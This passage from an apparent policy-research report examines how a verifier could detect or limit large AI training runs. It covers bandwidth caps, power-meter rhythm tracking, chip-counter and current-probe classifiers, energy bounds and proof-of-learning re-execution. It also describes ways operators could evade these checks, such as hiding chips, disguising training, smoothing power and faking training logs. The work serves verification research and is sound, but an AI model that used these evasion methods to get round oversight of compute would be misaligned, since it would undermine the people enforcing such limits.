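| 1 Gbit/s | 1.5 minutes | 14 | $13 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 15 minutes | 140 | $31 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 2.5 hours | 1,400 | $2.8 billion |
| 1 Mbit/s | 25 hours | 14,000 | No estimate |

The original DiLoCo experiments, on much smaller models, tested up to 2,000 steps between exchanges and found little loss of quality up to 1,000. A 100 Mbit/s cap would therefore barely hinder this kind of training. At 10 Mbit/s the run would need more than 1,000 steps between exchanges, which is still within the tested range, and Rahman's cost estimate is about 90 times higher. At 1 Mbit/s it would need seven times as many steps as DiLoCo's longest test.

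That last margin may not hold. Clymer cites research in which separate models trained on different subjects for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging, and still performed well. A 100-chip rack would take about four days to do that much training, much longer than the 25 hours needed to send an update. Models lose something when they cannot learn from each other's subjects, and nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model. If it did, even 1 Mbit/s would be too high a limit.

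### Does a fixed set stop low-communication training?

Rahman's paper appears inconsistent about whether the fixed set would prevent DiLoCo training. It describes the fixed set as "directly blocking the inter-node communication DiLoCo depends on", but in its simulations such training is workable over 100 Mbit/s connections, and Rahman says a run could pass 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic per site.

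The two statements are compatible only if the fixed set restricts slow links as well as fast ones. Rahman says it restricts "high-bandwidth communication", and 100 Mbit/s is 4,000 times slower than a standard 400 Gbit/s data-centre link. A pod could obey that rule and still have an ordinary internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues' definition is stricter because it limits all outside communication, but they leave the permitted speed as an open question. They also note that data can leave through a server's ordinary processor instead of the chips' own fast links, so limiting those links alone would not be enough.

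A fixed set that blocks only fast links will therefore not stop low-communication training. One that limits every route out of the pod to about 1 Mbit/s would stop the methods published so far. If the operator keeps a 100 Mbit/s connection for legitimate reasons, whether the fixed set stops this training depends on whether the verifier can check what passes through that connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) questions the long-term value of fixed sets because distributed training is improving quickly. This doubt is justified for fixed sets that block only fast links, but less so for those that put a very low cap on all traffic.

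Rahman objects that governments could not realistically impose bandwidth caps on the public internet. This objection concerns hidden sites. At a registered data centre, inspectors know which cables to look at, and a cap there would not affect home connections or hidden sites.

### Reinforcement learning resembles inference

In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may only generate text for a smaller group that computes the updates and sends back new weights. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged that their limits would not prevent this text generation. The cap could still slow the delivery of new weights, which used to require sending a lot of data. In one run spread over distant sites, sending a 32-billion-parameter model to the machines generating text took 14 minutes on average.

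*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that almost all of this traffic is unnecessary because of rounding. Chips usually generate text with 16-bit weights, and the BF16 format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit version changes, but a typical reinforcement-learning step moves it by only about 0.000003. The training machines keep 32-bit copies, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit version. After any single step, about 99% of the 16-bit weights are unchanged.

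The training machines can therefore send only the weights that changed, and the receiving machines end up with an identical model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each update from 14 GB to 140 MB. With 50 seconds of computing between updates, a 0.2 Gbit/s link was enough to keep the chips busy 90% of the time, compared with 20 Gbit/s for full updates. Miahi and Belilovsky measured models of up to 7 billion parameters. They expect the effect to be stronger in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, where rounding is coarser.

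Other groups have reached similar results. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about a hundredfold reduction with no loss of information, and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) applies compressed, exact updates to models with a trillion parameters. The method is also in commercial use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, generated text for its Composer 2 model on clusters in the United States and Europe. These clusters downloaded compressed weight changes from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Working this way can save companies money. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports 21% to 59% more tokens per dollar from cloud chips on ordinary links than from reserved clusters with specialised networks. Verifiers should therefore expect this traffic even from operators that follow the rules.

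A very low bandwidth cap would still slow distributed training. If the same compression worked on a 405-billion-parameter model, an update would be about 8 GB, which would take 11 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s and 18 hours at 1 Mbit/s. It is unclear how much an 18-hour delay would harm training. Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours would probably be acceptable, since models now spend longer on each task and updates are becoming less frequent.

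Clymer's larger worry is that an operator needs only a few unrestricted chips to compute the updates. If 5% of an operator's chips were hidden from the verifier, they could compute the updates while the other 95% generated text under the cap, and reinforcement learning might continue at close to its normal efficiency. By Clymer's account, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%, so a hidden 5% would be hard to rule out. Connection limits therefore depend on the registry of chips.

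### Pods that are large enough to train alone

A cap on traffic between pods has no effect on training inside a pod, and pods are getting bigger, partly because of inference. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that serving such a model efficiently may take about 128 chips. The links within a pod also have to be fast. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that inference tolerates delays less well than training because each forward pass has to finish much sooner, and gives 450 GB/s (3,600 Gbit/s) for the connections inside an H100 server.

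Rahman lists the standard units that chip makers offer. The table adds how long each would take to perform 10²⁴ operations on its own, at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed:

| Unit | Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GH200 NVL32 | 32 | 32 | 4,608 GB | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 164 | 13,824 GB | 6 months |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 233 | 49,152 GB | 4 months |
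| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 4,160 | 851,200 GB | 1 week |

A full TPU v5p pod could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks without sending any data outside the pod. Even the 128-chip pod that Scher and Thiergart chose would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, in under eight months. Connection limits can still obstruct a frontier run that needs tens of thousands of chips, but they do little to enforce a much lower threshold unless the pods are small.

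### What stricter limits would cost inference

Very low bandwidth caps are workable for text but too slow for most other data. At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Loading the model at 400 Gbit/s takes about 16 seconds. The verifier would have to confirm that only an approved model entered the pod during that time, because training updates could be sent then too. Images and video are a bigger problem, since a one-megabyte image would occupy a pod's whole connection for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

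Links between chips could be faster if a verifier checked the content of their traffic. The verifier would record what enters and leaves, then repeat a sample of the declared inference to see whether the outputs match. Even honest repetitions differ slightly, so some of the output remains unexplained. Clymer puts this share at about 1% in current prototypes. That would strongly limit the exchange of gradients but only weakly limit reinforcement learning, which can work with a small selection of the generated text. Clymer would want the share below 0.01%. The operator would also have to pay for the repeated computation and let a secure facility handle its model's weights, which a rival state might refuse.

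Limiting the memory in each pod would also restrict training more than inference. Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while 16-bit inference takes two, plus working space for the text being processed. A pod with just enough memory to hold a 405-billion-parameter model for inference could train a model with only about 50 billion parameters. Applying the 1,280 GB threshold that Rahman proposed for registering clusters would divide an NVL72 rack into groups of six chips. Each group could still serve Llama 3.1 405B, but the buyer would lose much of the benefit of a large rack. There is little public data on how much efficiency inference would lose in smaller pods. The limit would also restrict some harmless work, since a small model reading very long documents can need as much memory as a large model reading short ones.

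Erasing memory at intervals would prevent an undeclared model from building up on inference chips. Clymer describes filling the memory with random-looking data that the verifier can reproduce, checking samples of it, and then reloading the approved model. If this happened every few minutes, a 3 GB model could not arrive between erasures, because sending it at 0.8 Mbit/s takes more than eight hours. But a rack can have 19,200 GB of memory, so a check would have to cover more than 99.99% of it to rule out a hidden 1 GB model. Clymer doubts that this is practical on hardware whose makers do not disclose every store of memory. Reloading a 405-billion-parameter model every five minutes would take at least 5% of a pod's time, and users with long tasks would have to wait while the chips rebuilt their unfinished work.

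Clymer estimates that strict enough versions of these checks would delay training by at least a year with current algorithms, but had seen no prototype that met the standard. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful about repeating outputs and proving that declared inference fills the chips' memory. None of the checks on traffic would stop a developer from running many small experiments, one per rack, and sending out only the results. Clymer imagines each rack training a model about the size of GPT-3 every few hours. A few hours is far too short if each run uses as much compute as GPT-3's original training, which would take 100 H100s about three months. Smaller experiments could still help developers find algorithms that need even less communication.

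## Recognising training from power use and chip counters

Even where a cap on outside connections cannot stop training, a verifier might detect it from the chips' power use, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. The verifier can clamp its own meter around a supply cable without learning anything about the operator's code, data or weights.

### Why synchronous training has a rhythm

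Synchronised chips all compute at the same time, then all exchange gradients. Computing takes more power than communicating, so the whole building's power use rises and falls as the chips alternate between the two. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, treats these swings as an engineering problem for runs on tens of thousands of GPUs.

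*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the cycle using published measurements. In this model, the cycle repeats about once a second (1 hertz, or Hz). Computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Power can fall further in individual racks. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new type of power supply, describes drops of 80%.

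Researchers outside the companies have few measurements of whole buildings, and accounts differ on some details. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike in power rather than a dip. This hardly matters for detection, since either one produces a regular pattern when it repeats.

Ordinary inference uses power irregularly, because the amount of work changes as serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step.

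### Following the rhythm at a building's meter

A simple detector would look for a strong signal at one fixed frequency. Real runs defeat it without trying, because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours, and the frequency moves. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore borrows a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as it wanders. The tracker works on five-minute recordings:

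1. It subtracts the average power and cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame it computes a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It keeps 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
3. It compares each frequency with the median for that frame: L = ln(strength / median strength).
4. It finds the path through the frames that collects the most contrast while changing frequency as little as possible.
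5. It reports training if the path's score exceeds a threshold.

The score is

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where n is the number of frames and kⱼ is the position of the path in frame j, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz. A frequency ten times as strong as the median earns ln 10, or about 2.3, and moving to a neighbouring frequency costs 1. Following a strong signal as it drifts is therefore worthwhile. A recording of inference also has a best path, but that path only links unrelated bits of noise. One such recording scored 0.73, against a threshold of about 0.91.

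The team simulated data centres in which inference replaced the large training run, and set the detection threshold at the score that only 1% of those recordings exceeded. With this 1% false alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs, even when their frequency drifted widely. The detection rate of a fixed-frequency test fell from 98% to 23% once the typical drift reached 0.4 Hz.

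A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, a one-second cycle nearly cancelled out and detection fell to 32%. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

All of these recordings were simulated. The training part of the model follows Ko and Zhu, who could compare their profiles with real ones only qualitatively because companies keep building-level data private. The team developed the inference part itself and has not compared it with real data. In the main simulations, the large run also made up 90% of the computing load behind the meter, and small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest.

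The tracker could also miss training runs with long steps. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds per step, or 0.16 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches. Shorter cycles within each step might still show up, but the simulations do not cover this case. A verifier who knew of the problem could recalibrate the tracker to search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame holds 16 one-second cycles, and holding as many 6.2-second cycles would take a frame of about 100 seconds.

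The team also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Over eight strategies and 46 settings, the tracker caught at least 95% of runs in 43 settings. The strongest strategy the team found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. A real run lasts for days or months, though, so a verifier can add up weak evidence from many recordings. For each one, let p be the chance that a building without the large run would score as high. The recording then contributes a factor of

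1 / (2√p),

and the verifier raises an alarm when the product of all the factors passes 1,000. This keeps the chance of ever accusing a compliant building near 0.1%. A recording with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, and one with p = 0.5 contributes 0.7, which slightly weakens the case. The team compared each recording with 5,000 simulated ones, so the largest possible factor is about 35, and a plainly visible run would trigger the alarm after two recordings, or ten minutes.

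Even against the strongest strategy, this test detected 87% of runs within a day. In an experiment on a model with 30 million parameters, the strategy also increased the computation needed to reach the same loss by 93%. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

### Distributed and asynchronous runs

Low-communication training alone does not remove the rhythm, because the chips within each site still work in step. A meter there should still record the usual cycle.

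Campuses that train one model by conventional synchronisation all pause together, so their power meters should show the same rhythm at the same times. By comparing the meters, a verifier might be able to tell which registered campuses are working together, which satellite images and cluster reports cannot show. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would work less well for DiLoCo, whose sites compute independently between exchanges.

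Training may be harder to recognise from power use at very small sites. The deep swings in power draw come from many chips pausing at once, and on a single A100 the training cycle changed the draw by only about 0.4%. A site with 16 chips would fall somewhere between a single chip and a large cluster. If the site is unregistered, it has no meter to read.

Asynchronous training is a more direct challenge, and the tracker's main results exclude runs that abandon synchronous steps. An appendix to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests three decision rules on a simulated training job whose rhythm drifted widely and whose steps fell out of sync. Each rule combines several features of a recording. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a simple sum of the features detected 59% of the recordings, a logistic regression detected 47%, and a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision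 trees) detected all of them. The random forest used the shape of the power curve, so some evidence of training evidently remains even without a steady rhythm. But it also flagged every recording of several non-training workloads.

That test covers one job with irregular timing. No one has published power measurements of Decoupled DiLoCo, in which groups of chips called learners train without waiting for one another, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. The chips inside each learner still work in step, so each learner's power use should have a clear rhythm. That rhythm would be harder to detect if several learners shared a meter, because one may be computing while another is exchanging gradients.

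For two learners with the same frequency and swings of size A, the combined swing has the size

√(2A²(1 + cos φ)),

where φ is the difference in their timing. It is 2A when they are exactly in step and zero when they are exactly opposed. With N learners at random timings, the average squared swing is NA², compared with N²A² for learners in step. Eight learners would therefore produce a typical swing about 35% as large as a synchronised run of the same total size. If they also run at different speeds, as they would on mixed hardware, the remaining signal spreads over several frequencies, and the tracker follows only one.

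Work on electricity grids supports this reasoning. Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, simulated a 15-megawatt data centre running many independent training and fine-tuning jobs. Delaying the start of each job by a random few seconds cut the mean squared power fluctuation between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 67%, and choosing the delays carefully cut it by 74%. The power use of these separate jobs adds up in the same way as that of the parts of a single run.

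The effect of this blurring on a verifier depends on how many learners share each meter. Google DeepMind's long-distance test averaged two learners per region. All three decision rules caught a simulated training run that shared its meter equally with unrelated work, so two learners might well remain detectable. A single huge campus that uses many learners for reliability is a harder case. The verifier could ask for a separate meter on each learner's power supply, but this works only if the operator keeps each learner in its own part of the building. For this method, then, spreading a run over registered sites is less of a problem than running it asynchronously at one site.

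### False alarms and steadier power

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, which workloads other than training can also have. The same appendix reports tests of five workloads that do not train a model, including periodic inference, where requests arrive in regular waves. Every decision rule flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each workload, and all of the recordings of periodic inference.

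This seems to conflict with the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), which reports that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. That is probably right for a chatbot answering millions of unrelated users. But bulk jobs could produce regular cycles, for example when a company runs a model through a large set of test questions, or reserves some servers for reading prompts and keeps them constantly full. The chip's own power management can also produce them, and on an A100 it created a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz.

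A verifier could list the known rhythms at each building and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with rhythms from their instruments. Compiling the list would require some access, and the verifier could miss training runs that share a listed rhythm. The list also would not help at a site where the operator is allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, because the tracker would detect those jobs too, and a rhythm does not reveal how large a run is.

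During reinforcement learning, the power use of the machines that generate text probably looks like that of inference. To recognise the training, a verifier would have to find the smaller group of machines that computes the updates.

Operators have good reasons to remove the rhythm, because large, regular power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. According to *EasyRider*, some new data centres have failed to win approval for this reason. *EasyRider* describes a rack-mounted power supply that turns a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds, so a one-second rhythm would not show at the building's meter. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes a hybrid energy store for the same purpose.

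Chips and their software can also smooth power use. Nvidia has given its GB200 systems adjustable limits on how fast power can rise, a minimum power level, and timers that delay a drop in power. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that adds work during the dips and eases off at the peaks, and Oracle has used this software on real training jobs. It preferred software partly because the smoothing equipment in some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one or two years.

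The tracker can tolerate some smoothing of the power signal. In the simulations, removing half of the power variation around the training frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the range cut the rate to between 45% and 63%. An energy store large enough to flatten the load completely would leave no variation to detect.

Moving the meter between the energy store and the chips solves part of the problem, because the power there still rises and falls. A meter on the store would also work, since the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the rack, the verifier's meter has to be there too. Where the chips or their software do the smoothing, even the cable to the chip carries a steadier current, so no meter outside the chip can fully recover the slow rhythm. Honest operators will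 adopt these measures for the sake of the grid, so a verifier could not treat a flat power reading as suspicious.

### Sensors close to the chip

A sensor on a single GPU can pick up much finer detail than the pause between steps. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models in training and in inference, and of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier put 97% of recordings in the right category, including those of models it had not been trained on.

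The most useful clue was the optimiser update, when the chip mostly waits for memory and briefly draws less current. Each learner in an asynchronous run still has to make this update.

How a model is divided among chips may matter more, because the update takes longer when each chip has more weights to change. The models in the experiment had 4 to 21 billion parameters, each model on a single GPU. If an operator spread a 405-billion-parameter model over 10,000 chips without duplicating the optimiser's work, each chip would update only about 40 million weights, and the dip in current would be far shorter. An 80-billion-parameter model spread over 16 chips would leave 5 billion per chip, which is within the tested range. This suggests that training at small sites would be easier to recognise from a chip's current than training in a giant cluster, but no experiment has tested this. Step length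 also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained a complete update, but a five-second recording of a run with 6.2-second steps could miss the update.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without extra hardware. Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and reading nine of these counters once a second does not slow the chip. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy also stayed above 99% on types of GPU the classifier had not seen, provided it had learned from the other eight, which is encouraging for a verifier who has to keep up with new hardware. But all nine types came from Nvidia, and nobody has shown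 that the result carries over to Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

Even with 98% accuracy, the classifier would raise many false alarms across a whole data centre. It misclassified about 3% of the half-minute non-training recordings as training. At a site with 10,000 GPUs running only inference, that rate would produce around 300 false flags every half-minute. A verifier would have to combine evidence over time and across chips before sending anyone to investigate.

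Both teams also tested disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp left one disguise at a time out of their classifier's training data. The classifier then detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the four disguises, and 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule based on the optimiser's dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving their classifier after each. The hardest disguises were designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. The new classifier detected 43% to 87% of these when it had not been trained on that particular disguise, and all of them when it had. Runs on several GPUs were harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them.

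The operator's own software reads the chip counters, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip protects the counters from tampering and signs the readings. An outside probe does not rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install one on each monitored GPU and guard it.

Classifiers of this kind learn from examples of training, so new training methods can make them outdated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead uses a model that learns what is normal for a chip from recordings of the work the operator has declared, such as reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The model flags anything else. Because it uses no examples of training, detection does not in principle depend on whether the training is synchronous or which number format it uses.

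Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of actual inference, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour. It also left out the disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies.

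This method requires the verifier to know about inference rather than training. When the reference recordings left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. A reference recording that contains training is more dangerous, because the monitor may then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. References also go out of date. A monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, and a company that changes its models or serving software every few weeks would need new references each time.

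Kimpson's recordings also show that a classifier developed in one setting may not work in another. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier. On these recordings, one version wrongly labelled every example of declared prompt-reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those examples but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

| Method | Sensor | Tested on | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
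|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm tracker | Building meter, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute recordings; 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, 1 reading a second | Nine types of Nvidia GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
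| Kimpson | Current probe, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different workloads and different disguises. The sensors with the strongest experimental evidence would also be the hardest for a verifier to install at scale.

### How much computation a power reading leaves open

Recognising training does not show how much of it took place. Since every operation uses energy, a verifier might hope to read the total from the electricity meter. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. The total energy E over a period is

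E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of undeclared ones, r₁ and r₂ the average energy each kind takes, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The meter gives only E, so a given reading fits many combinations of the other quantities.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also built the rhythm tracker, measured this range on an A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Energy per operation ran from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Number format had by far the largest effect. Switching from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers cut the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of about 1.9, and where the chip stored them changed it by only 4%.

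The team summed up the uncertainty in a bound, β. It is the largest amount of undeclared work that a power reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the chip could have done in the declared format over the same period. Two things limit hidden work. It has to fit within the uncertainty about energy, and there has to be time left on the chip to do it. So β is the smaller of

h(r_max − r_min) / q + U / (qF) and γ(1 − h).

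Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and q is the lowest energy per undeclared operation. U is the uncertainty in background power, F is the chip's peak speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the format of the undeclared work.

For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the worst case is at h = 0.42, where the energy and time limits are equal. The measured values are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules for the declared work, 0.51 picojoules for the hidden work, and 41.2 watts for the background. With F at 312 trillion operations a second, the energy limit is 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the time limit is 2 × 0.58 = 1.16. The meter could therefore miss 16% more operations than the chip could have performed at 16 bits in the whole period.

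This figure already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the format of the declared work. It may still be too pessimistic, because it sets every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once, and perhaps no real workload could combine them all. Kimpson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an honest run and one with hidden work used the same total energy. The hidden work used 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If the verifier could be sure that the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, the upper figure would fall to 0.66.

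New chips could widen the gap, because hidden work at 4 bits on a B200 would make γ 4 instead of 2. With the A100's energy figures unchanged, the formula then gives a β of about 1.56, up from 1.16. This is only an illustration, since the B200's energy use is different and would have to be measured, but lower energy use per operation in narrower formats would raise β further.

Other evidence can bring the bound down. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it:

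| Condition | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran at 16 bits | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two tested language-model layers | 0.071 |
| Background power matches that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Repeating the work helps because the verifier can measure its energy use instead of allowing for the whole plausible range. But energy use also depends on voltage, which changes with the chip's clock speed, and no verifier can yet read the clock reliably from outside. Without a clock reading, repeating the work leaves β at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test one. The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the hidden work is, and no measurement at the site could confirm that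 assumption.

All these values come from A100s, using the chip's own energy counter rather than an outside meter, and the team offers no version for a whole building. Over 30 days, 1,000 A100s have a combined 16-bit capacity of about 8.1 × 10²³ operations. If, as a rough guide, the same fractions applied at that scale, a β of 1.16 would leave room for 9.4 × 10²³ undeclared operations, just under the 10²⁴ at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Even a β of 0.059 would leave room for 4.8 × 10²², nearly five times the level at which a training run would need approval.

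## Re-running or cryptographically proving a training run

A verifier can check whether a declared training run happened as the operator described by repeating part of it and seeing whether the same weights come out. This checks more than a power meter, which shows roughly how hard the chips worked. Distance between training sites does little to hinder the check, because a verifier can repeat in one place a segment that ten sites trained together. But the two computations must give nearly the same results, and low-precision formats, mixed chips and asynchronous updates all make that harder.

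### Committing to a run, then repeating parts of it

Jia and colleagues introduced the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). It lets developers show that they really trained a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. The developer keeps a log of the weights at intervals, the data that came between them, and settings such as the choice of optimiser. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log:

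d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ is one saved set of weights, xᵢ is the data used next in training, g is the training procedure, d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. Training from θᵢ on xᵢ must produce weights within ε of the next saved set.

A verifier checking rules on training could use the same idea as follows:

1. Before training, the operator commits to its data, code, settings and random seed by giving the verifier their hashes (short fingerprints).
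2. During training, it saves checkpoints (the weights and the optimiser's running averages) and hands over a hash of each.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The operator produces the data and checkpoints for those segments, and the verifier confirms that they match the hashes.
5. The verifier repeats each segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

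Shavit explains why this is harder for a treaty than for an ownership dispute. Jia and colleagues had to guard against outsiders who had the finished model but no record of its training. Under a treaty, the suspect is the operator, which knows the true history and might spend more than the original cost of training on a false one. Researchers had also found ways to fool the original scheme, including those described in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

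Shavit proposed several safeguards and left a provably secure protocol as an open problem. In one, the operator commits to its data and settings in advance, and firmware on the chips records weights at random moments. The operator can't prepare a false history that leads to those weights, because it doesn't know what they will be when it commits. Starting weights should come from an agreed random generator, so that no run can begin from the unexplained results of an earlier one. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

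*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a way to commit to the random seed and a test of the training data. A checkpoint tends to fit recently seen examples unusually well, and a verifier can use this to tell whether the operator really trained on a listed example. In experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but new attacks might still evade them.

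Few operators would hand their weights to a rival state. Shavit therefore suggested running the check on a neutral cluster cut off from outside networks. The operator would load its data there, and the verifier would learn only whether the check passed. That cluster would normally need enough memory for the whole model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Trusting What You Cannot See* by dividing a run into blocks of a few layers and a few steps. The operator records what enters and leaves each block, and a protected area of an ordinary processor repeats a sample of the blocks. They designed the system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, but it would also suit runs that place different layers at different sites, where the values at some block boundaries already travel over a network.

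### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of segments are false, the chance of finding at least one in 300 random checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 10% are false, 29 checks give about the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so sampling remains practical for very large models.

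Sampling is much worse at finding a single false segment. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. To find something so small, a verifier needs to check nearly every step or have other evidence of where to look. Shavit's chip snapshots could provide some of this evidence, because each one ties particular weights to a particular moment in the run.

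Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for each check but takes up more storage. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one checkpoint takes up about 4.9 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and Adam's two running averages.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the run | Computation to repeat 300 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9 petabytes | 30% of the run |
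| 100 | 49 petabytes | 3% |
| 10 | 490 petabytes | 0.3% |

If training were exactly repeatable, the operator could save much of this storage by keeping only a few checkpoints and a hash of every step, then rebuilding any missing checkpoint on request. Approximate repeatability isn't enough, because two nearly identical sets of weights have completely different hashes.

Re-running parts of a training run can verify only the run the operator declared, however many segments the verifier repeats. Every check could pass while other chips trained something else. Re-execution helps with Baker and colleagues' subgoals 1A and 1B, which are to verify that declared work happened as declared and that it followed the rules, but it can't find undeclared work at known or unknown sites. Shavit's scheme narrows this gap by requiring a matching transcript for every snapshot on an inspected chip. It has to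 exempt some chips, though, because firmware cannot reliably tell training from other scientific computing, and many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *HAWKEYE*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

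(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 can represent only multiples of 32 at that size, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

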